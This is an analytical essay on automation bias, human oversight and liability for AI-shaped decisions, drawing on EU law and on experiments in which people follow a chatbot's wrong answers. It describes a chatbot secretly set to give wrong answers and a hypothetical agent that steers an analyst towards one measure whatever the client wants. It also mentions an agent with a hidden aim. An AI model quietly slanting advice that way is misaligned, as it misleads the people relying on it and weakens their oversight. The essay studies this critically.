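In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require anyone to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice in the manual is still not enough, because the Article also says that oversight must be effective. The experiments on warnings support their argument, since people who learned that a chatbot was biased trusted it less but were not detectably less influenced by it.

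The duty also falls on the provider, who controls the system's design but not how the reviewer works. A bank that buys the system decides how much time its staff have for each application. Article 26 requires deployers like the bank to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think this requirement should include making overseers aware of automation bias, which Article 26 doesn't mention.

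The Act also relies on human judgment in deciding which systems count as high-risk. One exception covers some systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The provider decides whether the exception applies. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a system meant only to support a decision can still lead people to rely on it too much. If a provider wrongly counts on the reviewer to stay independent, the system escapes the rules meant to protect that independence.

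### Whether oversight rules make systems safer

Ben Green argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. He argued that the policies rest on an untested belief that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, a reviewer makes the algorithm look acceptable without making the decisions safer, and a government agency can then adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid accountability for the harm it causes. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes these points.

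Experiments can test the first part of this argument, which is about how well reviewers perform. The second part depends on what the agency would have done without a reviewer. If it would have rejected the algorithm, the oversight policy has allowed a flawed system into use. If it would have used the algorithm anyway, even a reviewer who catches two errors in ten is an improvement.

Wilson and colleagues also cite an analysis by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination also tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, and better than the person alone when it wasn't.

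This is discouraging for oversight, because organizations usually adopt an AI system when they think it is better than their staff. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a person alone 70% and the two together 85%, adding the person lowers accuracy. The reviewer might still be worth having if the errors she catches are much more serious than the ones she introduces.

Others think oversight can work if organizations design it properly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that it often fails, and that a reviewer who has responsibility but no real means of preventing harm creates an illusion of control. They propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, rather than by whether someone has been assigned to review.

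They also want to divide the work. For an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist would correct errors in individual patients' results. Someone else would track results over days or weeks to see whether the tool was becoming less accurate, and could have it retrained. A compliance officer would enforce the hospital's legal duties. The radiologist would no longer be the only safeguard, and the others would not have to make their judgments while looking at a single persuasive result.

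This is a good answer to the objection that oversight means one tired person clicking "approve". It answers Green's demand for evidence less well, because Gaube and colleagues offer a framework for designing oversight rather than a trial showing that the design prevented harm. They and Green could probably agree that an agency shouldn't count an untested reviewer as a safeguard.

### How often people follow wrong answers

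Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants, that tested whether people notice an AI's mistakes. The experiments used versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

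In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven problems alone, while 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on just over half the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

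| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, set to be wrong | 31.5% |

The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many participants would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. The table allows a better estimate: when the chatbot was wrong, having it available lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. Participants consulted it on 52.8% of those problems, so if it affected only those answers, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points. In 100 consultations with a wrong chatbot, then, participants followed its answer about 80 times, but would have been right without it in only about 27 of those cases.

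Both kinds of failure matter for oversight. The AI changed the judgment of the 27 for the worse. Most of the rest would apparently have been wrong without it, so even complete independence wouldn't have made them useful reviewers of these problems.

People with access to the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% for those without it. Some of the added confidence was justified, since they did slightly better overall. But their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. A supervisor who relied on reviewers to flag the cases they felt unsure about would miss many of the errors.

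Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as accepting an AI's output without critical evaluation, and they apply the term to following a wrong answer. Across the three experiments, participants who consulted a wrong chatbot followed it 73.2% of the time, overrode it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overrode it but were still wrong 7.1% of the time. These figures don't measure how much people thought, so someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and made the same mistake would count as having surrendered. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, which suggests that ability mattered as well as effort.

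Giving reviewers with long queues more time may improve their own reasoning without making them much more willing to reject the AI's. In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. They got fewer problems right than participants with unlimited time, with or without the chatbot. But when they consulted it, they followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% against 74.6%).

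### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A good reviewer sometimes needs to say that she can't judge a case and pass it to someone who can. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that people rarely admit they don't know when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

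In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a fixed set of wrong AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Having to ask made little difference. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as search summaries do, and only 1% of answers were "I don't know" or the equivalent, compared with 35% without AI.

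People with access to the AI were also correct about a third as often as people without it when they had no money at stake (9.2% against 27.5%). In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with the AI averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those without it. People with the AI gave more answers but got fewer right, so it must have replaced some right answers as well as supplying answers where people would otherwise have given none.

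Marcoccia and colleagues say that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, since the AI was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who has found chatbots reliable about films has a reason to pass on an answer she can't check, and the experiment gave her no sign that these questions were different. The researchers acknowledge that people might behave differently with an AI that is usually right. Such an AI seems closer to what most workplaces use, although its rare errors may be even harder to notice.

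A radiologist who has only a scan and can't interpret it might ask a colleague. If the screen also shows an AI diagnosis, her uncertainty may disappear even though she knows no more about the patient. This is a problem for oversight because her uncertainty would have told the hospital that the case needed a second opinion.

### Remedies and their costs

Some of the clearest results come from experiments that paid people for accuracy. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. In Marcoccia and colleagues' fourth experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

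| Experiment and measure | No payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave: overrode wrong AI answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Shaw and Nave: followed correct AI answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues: declined to answer, AI available | 2% | 8% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues: declined to answer, no AI | 32% | 41% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues: correct answers, AI available | 11% | 16% |

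The first two rows are encouraging because people became more selective, not just more suspicious. But they still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers. Shaw and Nave also combined the payment with feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Most employers could not provide that feedback, since a bank that could immediately tell a loan officer whether each assessment was right wouldn't need her to review them.

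In the film experiment, paying participants did much less to bring back "I don't know" answers. By a rough calculation from the published averages, paid participants with the AI lost about 6 cents per question, while those without it lost about half a cent. Ten cents is a small incentive, and a professional who could lose her license might be more careful. But she might also refer too many cases, or follow the AI because that is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

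Another remedy is to make correcting an AI as easy as agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. Many organizations may create this problem, for example by letting staff approve a recommendation with one click but requiring a written explanation if they reject it. Organizations could ask for a short explanation in both cases, though that would take more time and people might paste in the AI's own reasons.

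Reviewers could also commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. This gives them something to compare with its output, but they may still abandon it. More than half of the investors who heard personal arguments from an AI after ranking drug companies changed their rankings. The German bankers also moved their risk ratings towards the AI's after assessing the loans themselves.

Shaw and Nave's results suggest another limit to committing first. If people lose a right answer in about 27 of every 100 consultations with a wrong chatbot, committing to their own answer first could prevent at most about 27 of the roughly 80 errors they passed on. In the other cases, they would mostly have committed to a wrong answer. Reviewers who commit first also have to do the whole assessment themselves, which removes much of the time saving that led the organization to buy the system.

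The organization could prevent the reviewer from changing her first judgment after she sees the AI's answer, and have a third person decide when the two disagree. The AI then can't influence her judgment, although it can still influence the third person's. This is expensive to do for every case, but feasible for a sample or for the decisions that could do the most harm.

The two-person rule for biometric matches relies on similar reasoning. If each reviewer misses 80% of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 64%. But two people who look at the same blurry photograph next to the same confident match are likely to make the same mistakes, so the figure could be close to 80%. Asking them to check separately stops them from influencing each other, but the AI can still influence both.

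Hearing the best case for each option is meant to counter one-sided advice. The closest test so far is the sepsis trial, in which doctors who saw a list of treatments without arguments did no better than doctors without AI. Arguments might have helped them choose, but would also have added reading time, and some lists would still have lacked the best treatment.

Organizations can also interrupt reviewers with prompts that make them think, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants reviewed plans that an AI had written for a writing project. Some prompts were about the plan's assumptions, and others were "what if" questions. Before and after the prompt, participants rated whether the plan was ready, and the researchers counted how many changed their rating.

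A reviewer who changes her rating has reconsidered, but her judgment may not have improved, since she could just as easily reject a good plan. Any measure that makes reviewers more suspicious has this problem. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that efforts to prevent automation bias could lead overseers to reject correct outputs, which might mean refusing a loan to someone who should have had it. Prompts also add time to every case, and people who see the same one fifty times a day may start dismissing it.

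### When neither option is wrong

All these remedies are easiest to judge when the AI has made a mistake. They help less when the AI favors one conclusion without making a mistake. A reviewer of the Greenfields report would find no error in its use of yield per hectare, so nothing would prompt her to ask about yield per dollar, even if she were better at finding errors.

A consistent bias in an AI system's choices is also hard to detect from a single case. If a system that ranks job applicants always preferred long experience to high test scores, a manager reviewing its choices might find a well-qualified person at the top of every list and approve them all. Only someone who looked at several hundred choices together would discover that test scores had never made a difference. This is a strong argument for the long-term monitoring that Gaube and colleagues propose, provided that it tracks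 choices as well as errors.

Even then, people may disagree about whether the pattern is a problem. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats it as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. If the system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview, the ratio is 75%, so it fails the provider's test. An employer could still look at the applicants and conclude that the process was fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed threshold. Without an agreed right answer, neither a reviewer who accepts the system's choices nor her critics can easily show whether she judged them independently.

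The reviewer also doesn't control some choices. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, points out that an AI system can shape a decision before anyone reviews it, for instance by representing a person's need as a predicted cost. A caseworker can overrule a score that looks wrong, but she usually can't change how need is measured, and after a year of working with the scores she may no longer think to question it.

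### What a signature then shows

A reviewer's signature shows that someone with authority had the chance to object and did not. If she is competent and had enough time, the signature is also some evidence that the work contains no obvious errors. It doesn't show that she would have made the same decision without the AI, or that she considered any alternative.

EU data protection law has already dealt with this difference. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. An organization could try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign each decision. But in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice looked at how the whole lending decision was made. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a loan decision can still count as automated if it was decisively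 based on the score, even if someone at the bank had real power to decide otherwise. They argue that following Article 14 would not change that.

It is hard to prove afterward that a reviewer relied too much on the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one decision is rarely enough evidence of bias, and that experts would probably have to look at records such as the time spent on each case. If a loan officer approved 60 applications in 20 minutes, she can't have examined them closely. But if she spent ten minutes on each, the time alone wouldn't show whether she formed her own view or just read the AI's explanation.

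The share of AI outputs that reviewers overrule doesn't show whether they are judging independently. A rate of 2% could mean that the AI is very good or that reviewers would approve almost anything. An organization could learn more by hiding the AI's output on a random sample of cases. If reviewers agree with the AI 95% of the time when they can see its answer but only 70% when they can't, many of their approvals depend on seeing it and are not independent opinions. The comparison wouldn't show whether the AI or the reviewer was right when they disagreed.

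## Who is accountable for a decision that AI shaped

Suppose an analyst at a consulting firm signs a report for a farming cooperative like Greenfields. She measures yield per hectare, estimates a benefit above the board's threshold, and recommends extending the advisory service to every farm. The board agrees. Harvests rise over the next two years, but only because farmers spend more on fertilizer, and several farms go bankrupt. If she had measured yield per dollar, her estimate would have fallen below the threshold.

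Her AI agent argued for hectares before she had thought about the question. She never asked about the alternative, and she sincerely believes the choice was her own.

The farmers could blame the analyst, her employer, the agent's deployer or the agent's developer. Here the consulting firm is both the employer that set the deadline and decided who would check her work, and the deployer that chose the agent and wrote its standing instructions. These roles can belong to different organizations, as when a radiologist employed by one company uses a hospital's AI system to read scans.

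### Control and knowledge

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias sets out two usual conditions for holding someone responsible for an action. The person must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely between alternatives.

The analyst meets the second condition, control, in the ordinary sense. Nobody stopped her from using yield per dollar, and the agent could have calculated it in minutes. Matthias contrasts such cases with that of a technician who steers a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars using signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, we don't blame the technician, who could hardly have prevented it.

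Unattributed influence mainly weakens the first condition, knowledge. The analyst knew that she was measuring yield per hectare, but not that the agent's argument had persuaded her. This kind of ignorance is usually a poor excuse. A manager who rejects an applicant because of a prejudice he hasn't noticed is still responsible for the rejection. It matters more that the analyst didn't know her conclusion depended on the measure, and she could have found that out by trying both measures.

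Influence can also undermine control if it is strong enough. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for a decision if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Brainwashing, subliminal persuasion and strong nudging violate the second requirement. An argument that the analyst could read and dispute seems far from brainwashing, although an agent with a hidden aim would come closer.

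Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. He can't blame the coin, because he knew the result would be random and accepted the risk of an arbitrary choice. The analysts in Anthropic's trial also followed coin flips on most of their analytical decisions, but they didn't know it, so they never had the chance to accept or refuse that risk.

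### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that for ordinary machines, the operating manual determines whether the operator or the manufacturer is responsible. The manual describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it. She is responsible if she burns down her house with a candle that worked normally, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which costs his company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay because the system had changed its own behavior since leaving the factory, and the building's owner could not have predicted it either. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this,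 where nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible. He thinks society must either live with the gap or give up these machines, and he considers giving them up unrealistic.

The Greenfields case is different because a person made the decision. Matthias considers having an expert check the output of a system that diagnoses lung cancer, but he rejects the idea because the system is meant for places that, unlike Greenfields, have no expert.

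The agent in Anthropic's trial was also more predictable than the elevator, since it nearly always chose the same options even when it wasn't told to take sides. A developer can't foresee every answer, but it can measure a tendency like this and tell users about it. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible if it sells a machine without properly describing its dangers in the manual.

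### The moral crumple zone

Someone may still be blamed when there is a gap in responsibility. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that blame often falls on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organizations behind it.

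One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that the designers had given them misleading information. The plant's managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks but chose not to shut down the reactor to fix it.

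The analyst also had no indicator showing that the agent nearly always chose hectares. But she was in a much better position than the operators, who had to interpret false readings during an emergency. She could have asked for the case against hectares at any time. She would be closer to a crumple zone if her firm had told her to finish five such reports a day and then blamed her alone for the result.

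### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners want humans to stay in control of decisions to use force, but a soldier who presses a button whenever a light goes on has very little control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for the kind of control that would justify holding people responsible.

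The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its human users, to respond to the relevant moral reasons and facts. An image classifier illustrates how a system can fail this condition. It seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it gave good answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow.

At Greenfields, the test is whether the measure would have changed if the board's priorities had been different. If the board had cared mainly about farmers' costs, a system that met the condition would have switched to yield per dollar, or at least checked which measure to use. An agent that argues for yield per hectare whatever the client wants fails this test unless the analyst corrects it. The board is also partly at fault because it hadn't said what it meant by productivity.

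The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show how an organization can fail this condition without anyone meaning harm. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume the commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, the developer of the analyst's agent may know about its lean but assume professionals make up their own minds, while the analyst accepts responsibility for her report but doesn't know about the lean.

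This fits the case better than Matthias's gap, because someone could have known everything necessary, but the knowledge and the responsibility ended up with different people. It is also easier to fix, since the developer could tell the analyst about the lean, or the law could hold the developer responsible for it.

### The duty to know how one decides

Others deny that there is any gap, because professionals have a duty to know how they reach their decisions and are at fault if they don't. The research institute Ai2 takes this position in *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, a November 2026 report on interviews with 17 scientists. It states that scientists who delegate tasks to AI remain responsible for how the work is done, and that someone who delegates a data analysis needs to understand which methods the agent used.

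Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven provide some support for this view. A drunk driver may be in no state to avoid an accident, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, a pilot should check before takeoff that the plane's automated systems will let him do his job. If he skips the check and later can't avoid a collision, his responsibility traces back to that omission. They add that designers must not make such checks unduly difficult.

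A duty to know what influenced a decision is hard to meet because people often can't know. In *Invisible Judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a US magistrate judge, writes that every ruling rests on dozens of "micro-judgments", such as which filing to read first. She could describe her general process but could not identify every micro-judgment that shaped a ruling. It would be unfair to blame the analyst for failing to do what an experienced judge can't do either.

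But the analyst could meet the duty by reporting the estimate for each measure, even if she never discovered why she preferred hectares. It is reasonable to expect this of her as long as her employer gives her the time.

It works less well for choices that appear only in the agent's code. The more of these choices an agent makes without listing them, the more responsibility should move to the people who designed it that way.

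### How observers divide the blame

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people tended to blame the human rather than the AI when something went wrong, even when that human was themselves. In four studies, 1,801 people read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member had caused the mistake. Participants rated the responsibility of a human member, either themselves or someone else, from 0 to 100.

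| Human whose responsibility participants rated | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves (study 1) | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Another employee, serious harm (study 2) | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| Another employee, minor harm (study 2) | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Themselves (study 3) | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Another employee (study 4) | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Themselves (study 4) | 55.6 | 45.3 |

Participants saw the AI as more constrained than a human colleague, which seems to be why they held the human more responsible. This is some evidence for Elish's argument, since they shifted blame to the human without any information about who was at fault. Self-interest may still have played a part, because in study 4 people gave themselves less responsibility than others gave to another employee. But the researchers did not register their plans in advance, and the mistakes were imaginary and had no consequences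 for participants. Someone who could lose her job over a real mistake might be much quicker to blame the AI.

The AI was also a teammate in these studies. An advisor usually leaves the final act to someone else, which can affect blame. In an experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told the other to make money, and the second party decided to do it by hacking banks. Participants put more blame on whichever party did the hacking, human or AI.

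In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) used real money to test how much people blame others for following advice. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some had first read advice from GPT-4 or a person. Then 633 Americans could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each choice, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

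Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice. They spent about a fifth less if the person had received selfish advice, whether it came from an AI (4.33) or a human (4.35). They spent more, 6.12 points, if the person had acted selfishly against generous advice. When asked to divide responsibility, evaluators assigned slightly less to an AI advisor than to a human one (35.7 against 37.8 out of 100).

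So people are judged somewhat less harshly when they were given bad advice, but only if others know about it. The evaluators knew what each person had been advised to do. An analyst who has forgotten the agent's part can't mention it in her defense, so others will judge her as if she had decided alone.

Evidence is mixed on whether people use AI to avoid blame. Leib and colleagues cite a study in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred human advisors to algorithms. They also cite experiments in which people were more dishonest when they delegated a task to AI than when they did it themselves. People may therefore use AI to distance themselves from an act even if they don't expect it to take the blame afterward. Blaming AI doesn't seem to work well in court, where judges have fined lawyers between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on AI-generated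 advice.

### When the human and the AI disagree

Jurors may judge professionals partly by whether they agreed with the AI. Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to imagine being jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The figures come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by AZmed, which sells AI for radiology.

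| What the AI did | Found the radiologist liable for the missed bleed | Found the radiologist liable for the missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |

This gives professionals a reason to defer. A radiologist who makes an error is safer legally if the AI made it too than if she disagreed with the AI, even if she thought equally hard in both cases. The difference has some basis, because an AI detecting the bleed is evidence that a careful reader could have found it too. But that detection doesn't show how often the AI raises false alarms. When jurors learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who found the radiologist liable for missing the bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%.

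Jurors were also less likely to side with the patient against a radiologist who had agreed with the AI if they knew how often the AI missed bleeds. The share who did so fell from a half to a third, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Greenfields has no comparable error rates, because choosing hectares isn't an error. The closest equivalent would be how often the agent recommends hectares and how often that changes the conclusion.

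### The SCHUFA ruling

European data protection law already allows courts to look beyond the person who formally makes a decision, as the case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA showed. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that its clients made the decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice rejected that defense. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

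The Court relied partly on the German judges' finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, according to an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog about constitutional law. It also reasoned that people could otherwise be left without an explanation of their score. The bank would make the decision but would generally lack the information to explain the score, while SCHUFA would have the information but no duty to provide it.

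The ruling would probably not help the Greenfields farmers, because Article 22 covers decisions about individual people and the report was about a service for everyone. The agent also gave the analyst an argument to consider, whereas SCHUFA gave the bank a number. But the Court's approach suits cases of unattributed influence, because it depends on how decisions usually turn out, not on what the decision-maker remembers. If a firm's loan officers reject nearly everyone an AI marks as risky, their sincere belief that they decide for themselves would not prove that they do.

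The Court gave no percentage for "draws strongly". A bank that refuses 99% of applicants with low scores clearly does, but one that refuses 70% of them might not. This rate is also an imperfect test, since a bank might have refused most of the same people without the scores.

In a later case, a mobile phone provider in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled in February 2025 that people in this position have a right to detailed information about how the assessment worked, according to Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025). The information must be clear enough for them to understand and challenge the result, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. SCHUFA has since introduced a simpler scoring model and a free account where people can see their scores, according to PwC Legal.

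An explanation of an AI's score may not cover how the score affected the person who used it. A bank could explain exactly how the AI rated an applicant without knowing whether the loan officer would have approved the applicant without seeing the rating.

### Judges and the duty to state reasons

Judges face this problem most directly, because the law requires them to explain their decisions. In Europe, the right to a fair trial includes a right to a reasoned judgment. Judges must address the arguments that could decide the case, so the parties can see that the court heard them and can decide whether to appeal.

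The duty generally doesn't require judges to reveal what actually led them to their decision. Some legal scholars think it should, while others think judges need only give reasons they sincerely believe justify the ruling. A judge could meet the second standard even if an AI's summary had swayed her towards one side.

Unattributed AI influence does little harm in many cases. An appeal court can check whether a judge's reasons support the ruling without knowing what led the judge to it. If the law allows only one answer and the judge gives it with good reasons, it hardly matters who thought of those reasons first.

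AI influence matters much more when several outcomes are defensible than when only one is. Suppose a judge could reasonably impose a sentence of two or three years, and an AI summary puts the aggravating facts first. She chooses three years and sincerely cites the seriousness of the crime. If the summary had begun with the defendant's remorse, she might have chosen two years and cited that. Either decision could survive an appeal, and the defendant would never learn that the order of the summary had added a year to his sentence.

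Human assistants create the same risk. Dominguez Braswell notes that when a law clerk writes a memo, the clerk's choices about framing become part of the judge's thinking unnoticed. But an AI tool can make these choices in seconds and present only a polished answer. She considers this far more dangerous than invented facts. She suggests that AI tools record a judge's first inclination and show it to the judge later, or compare the judge's framing of an issue with each party's.

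With such a record, a judge could report that her view had changed after she used the AI, a change she might otherwise forget. But Dominguez Braswell thinks the record should be as private as a judge's notes. If it were, the parties could not use it in an appeal and would benefit only indirectly, through more careful rulings.

### Negligence and product liability

To win a negligence claim, the farmers would generally have to show that the analyst owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent professional, and caused their losses by doing so. Her sincerity would not protect her, because the standard applies to her conduct.

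But choosing hectares was probably not negligent. English courts, for example, generally don't find professionals negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts. The farmers would do better to argue that the analyst should have told the board that the conclusion depended on which measure she used. The UK Supreme Court imposed a similar duty on doctors in 2015, when it held that they must tell patients about reasonable alternatives to a treatment. Courts might not extend that duty to data analysis, and the analyst may have owed a duty only to the cooperative that hired her firm.

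For this claim, the farmers would only have to show that the board would have decided differently if it had seen both estimates. They wouldn't have to prove that AI influenced her. If they succeeded, her employer would usually have to pay, because employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence at work.

A claim against the developer would be harder. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. It lets people claim compensation without proving the manufacturer was careless. But it covers harm such as injuries, damaged property and lost data, whereas the farmers lost money. They would also have to show that a preference for one sound method is a defect.

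If an AI's lean towards one treatment injured a patient, the directive would be more useful. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, but the patient would still need to show that the defect or link was likely.

Whether the farmers could prove that the agent changed the analyst's choice would depend on what the court compared that choice with. By the earlier calculation from Anthropic's trial, about 84% of the choices that matched the agent's lean would have gone the other way under the opposite lean, but only about 42% (36 of every 86) would have been different without AI. English and American civil courts usually require proof that a claim is more likely than not to be true. By that standard, the farmers might win if the court used an agent with the opposite lean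 as the comparison, but lose if it used no agent.

Neither figure shows what happened to this analyst, and her own testimony would help the developer. She would truthfully say that she chose hectares herself, because yield per hectare doesn't change with the price of fertilizer.

### Who could have prevented the harm, and who could prove it

One way to divide accountability is to ask what each candidate could have done beforehand and what evidence each would have afterward.

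| Candidate | Could have prevented the harm by | Could later provide |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Reporting both measures | Her code and notes, and an unreliable memory |
| Firm, as employer | Requiring alternatives in every report and allowing time for them | Deadlines, drafts and review records |
| Firm, as deployer | Testing the agent's lean and instructing it to list its choices | Saved conversations and the agent's instructions |
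| Developer | Measuring the lean and telling users about it, or making the agent present both sides | Test results and the same version of the model |

The analyst had the easiest remedy, since a second estimate would have taken her minutes. That justifies some blame, though less if her firm never asked for alternatives and her colleagues didn't provide them either. It doesn't justify making her pay for several bankruptcies that she didn't intend to cause and couldn't afford to cover.

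The firm is the better candidate to pay compensation. It could have prevented the harm in two ways, it holds most of the records, and it profits from the faster work that the agent makes possible. It can also buy insurance, and it may be able to recover some of the money from the developer under their contract. Most importantly, it would be liable for a report that hid an important choice, whoever had made that choice and whether or not the analyst had noticed the agent's influence.

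A small firm may not be able to test an agent properly, and having thousands of firms repeat the same tests would be wasteful. The developer can measure an agent's bias once for all its customers. If it knows that its agent nearly always recommends hectares and doesn't tell them, it should share liability. But the developer doesn't know what each client needs, so making it fully liable would give firms less reason to check whether a method suits the client.

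The evidence could also disappear before anyone looks for it. The farmers may go bankrupt years after the report, by which time the firm may have deleted the conversation and the developer may have retired the model. Courts could respond by holding missing records against whoever should have kept them. This would give the firm a reason to save conversations and the developer a reason to keep old models available for testing. Those records and models would help the farmers more than cross-examining an analyst who believes the choice was hers.
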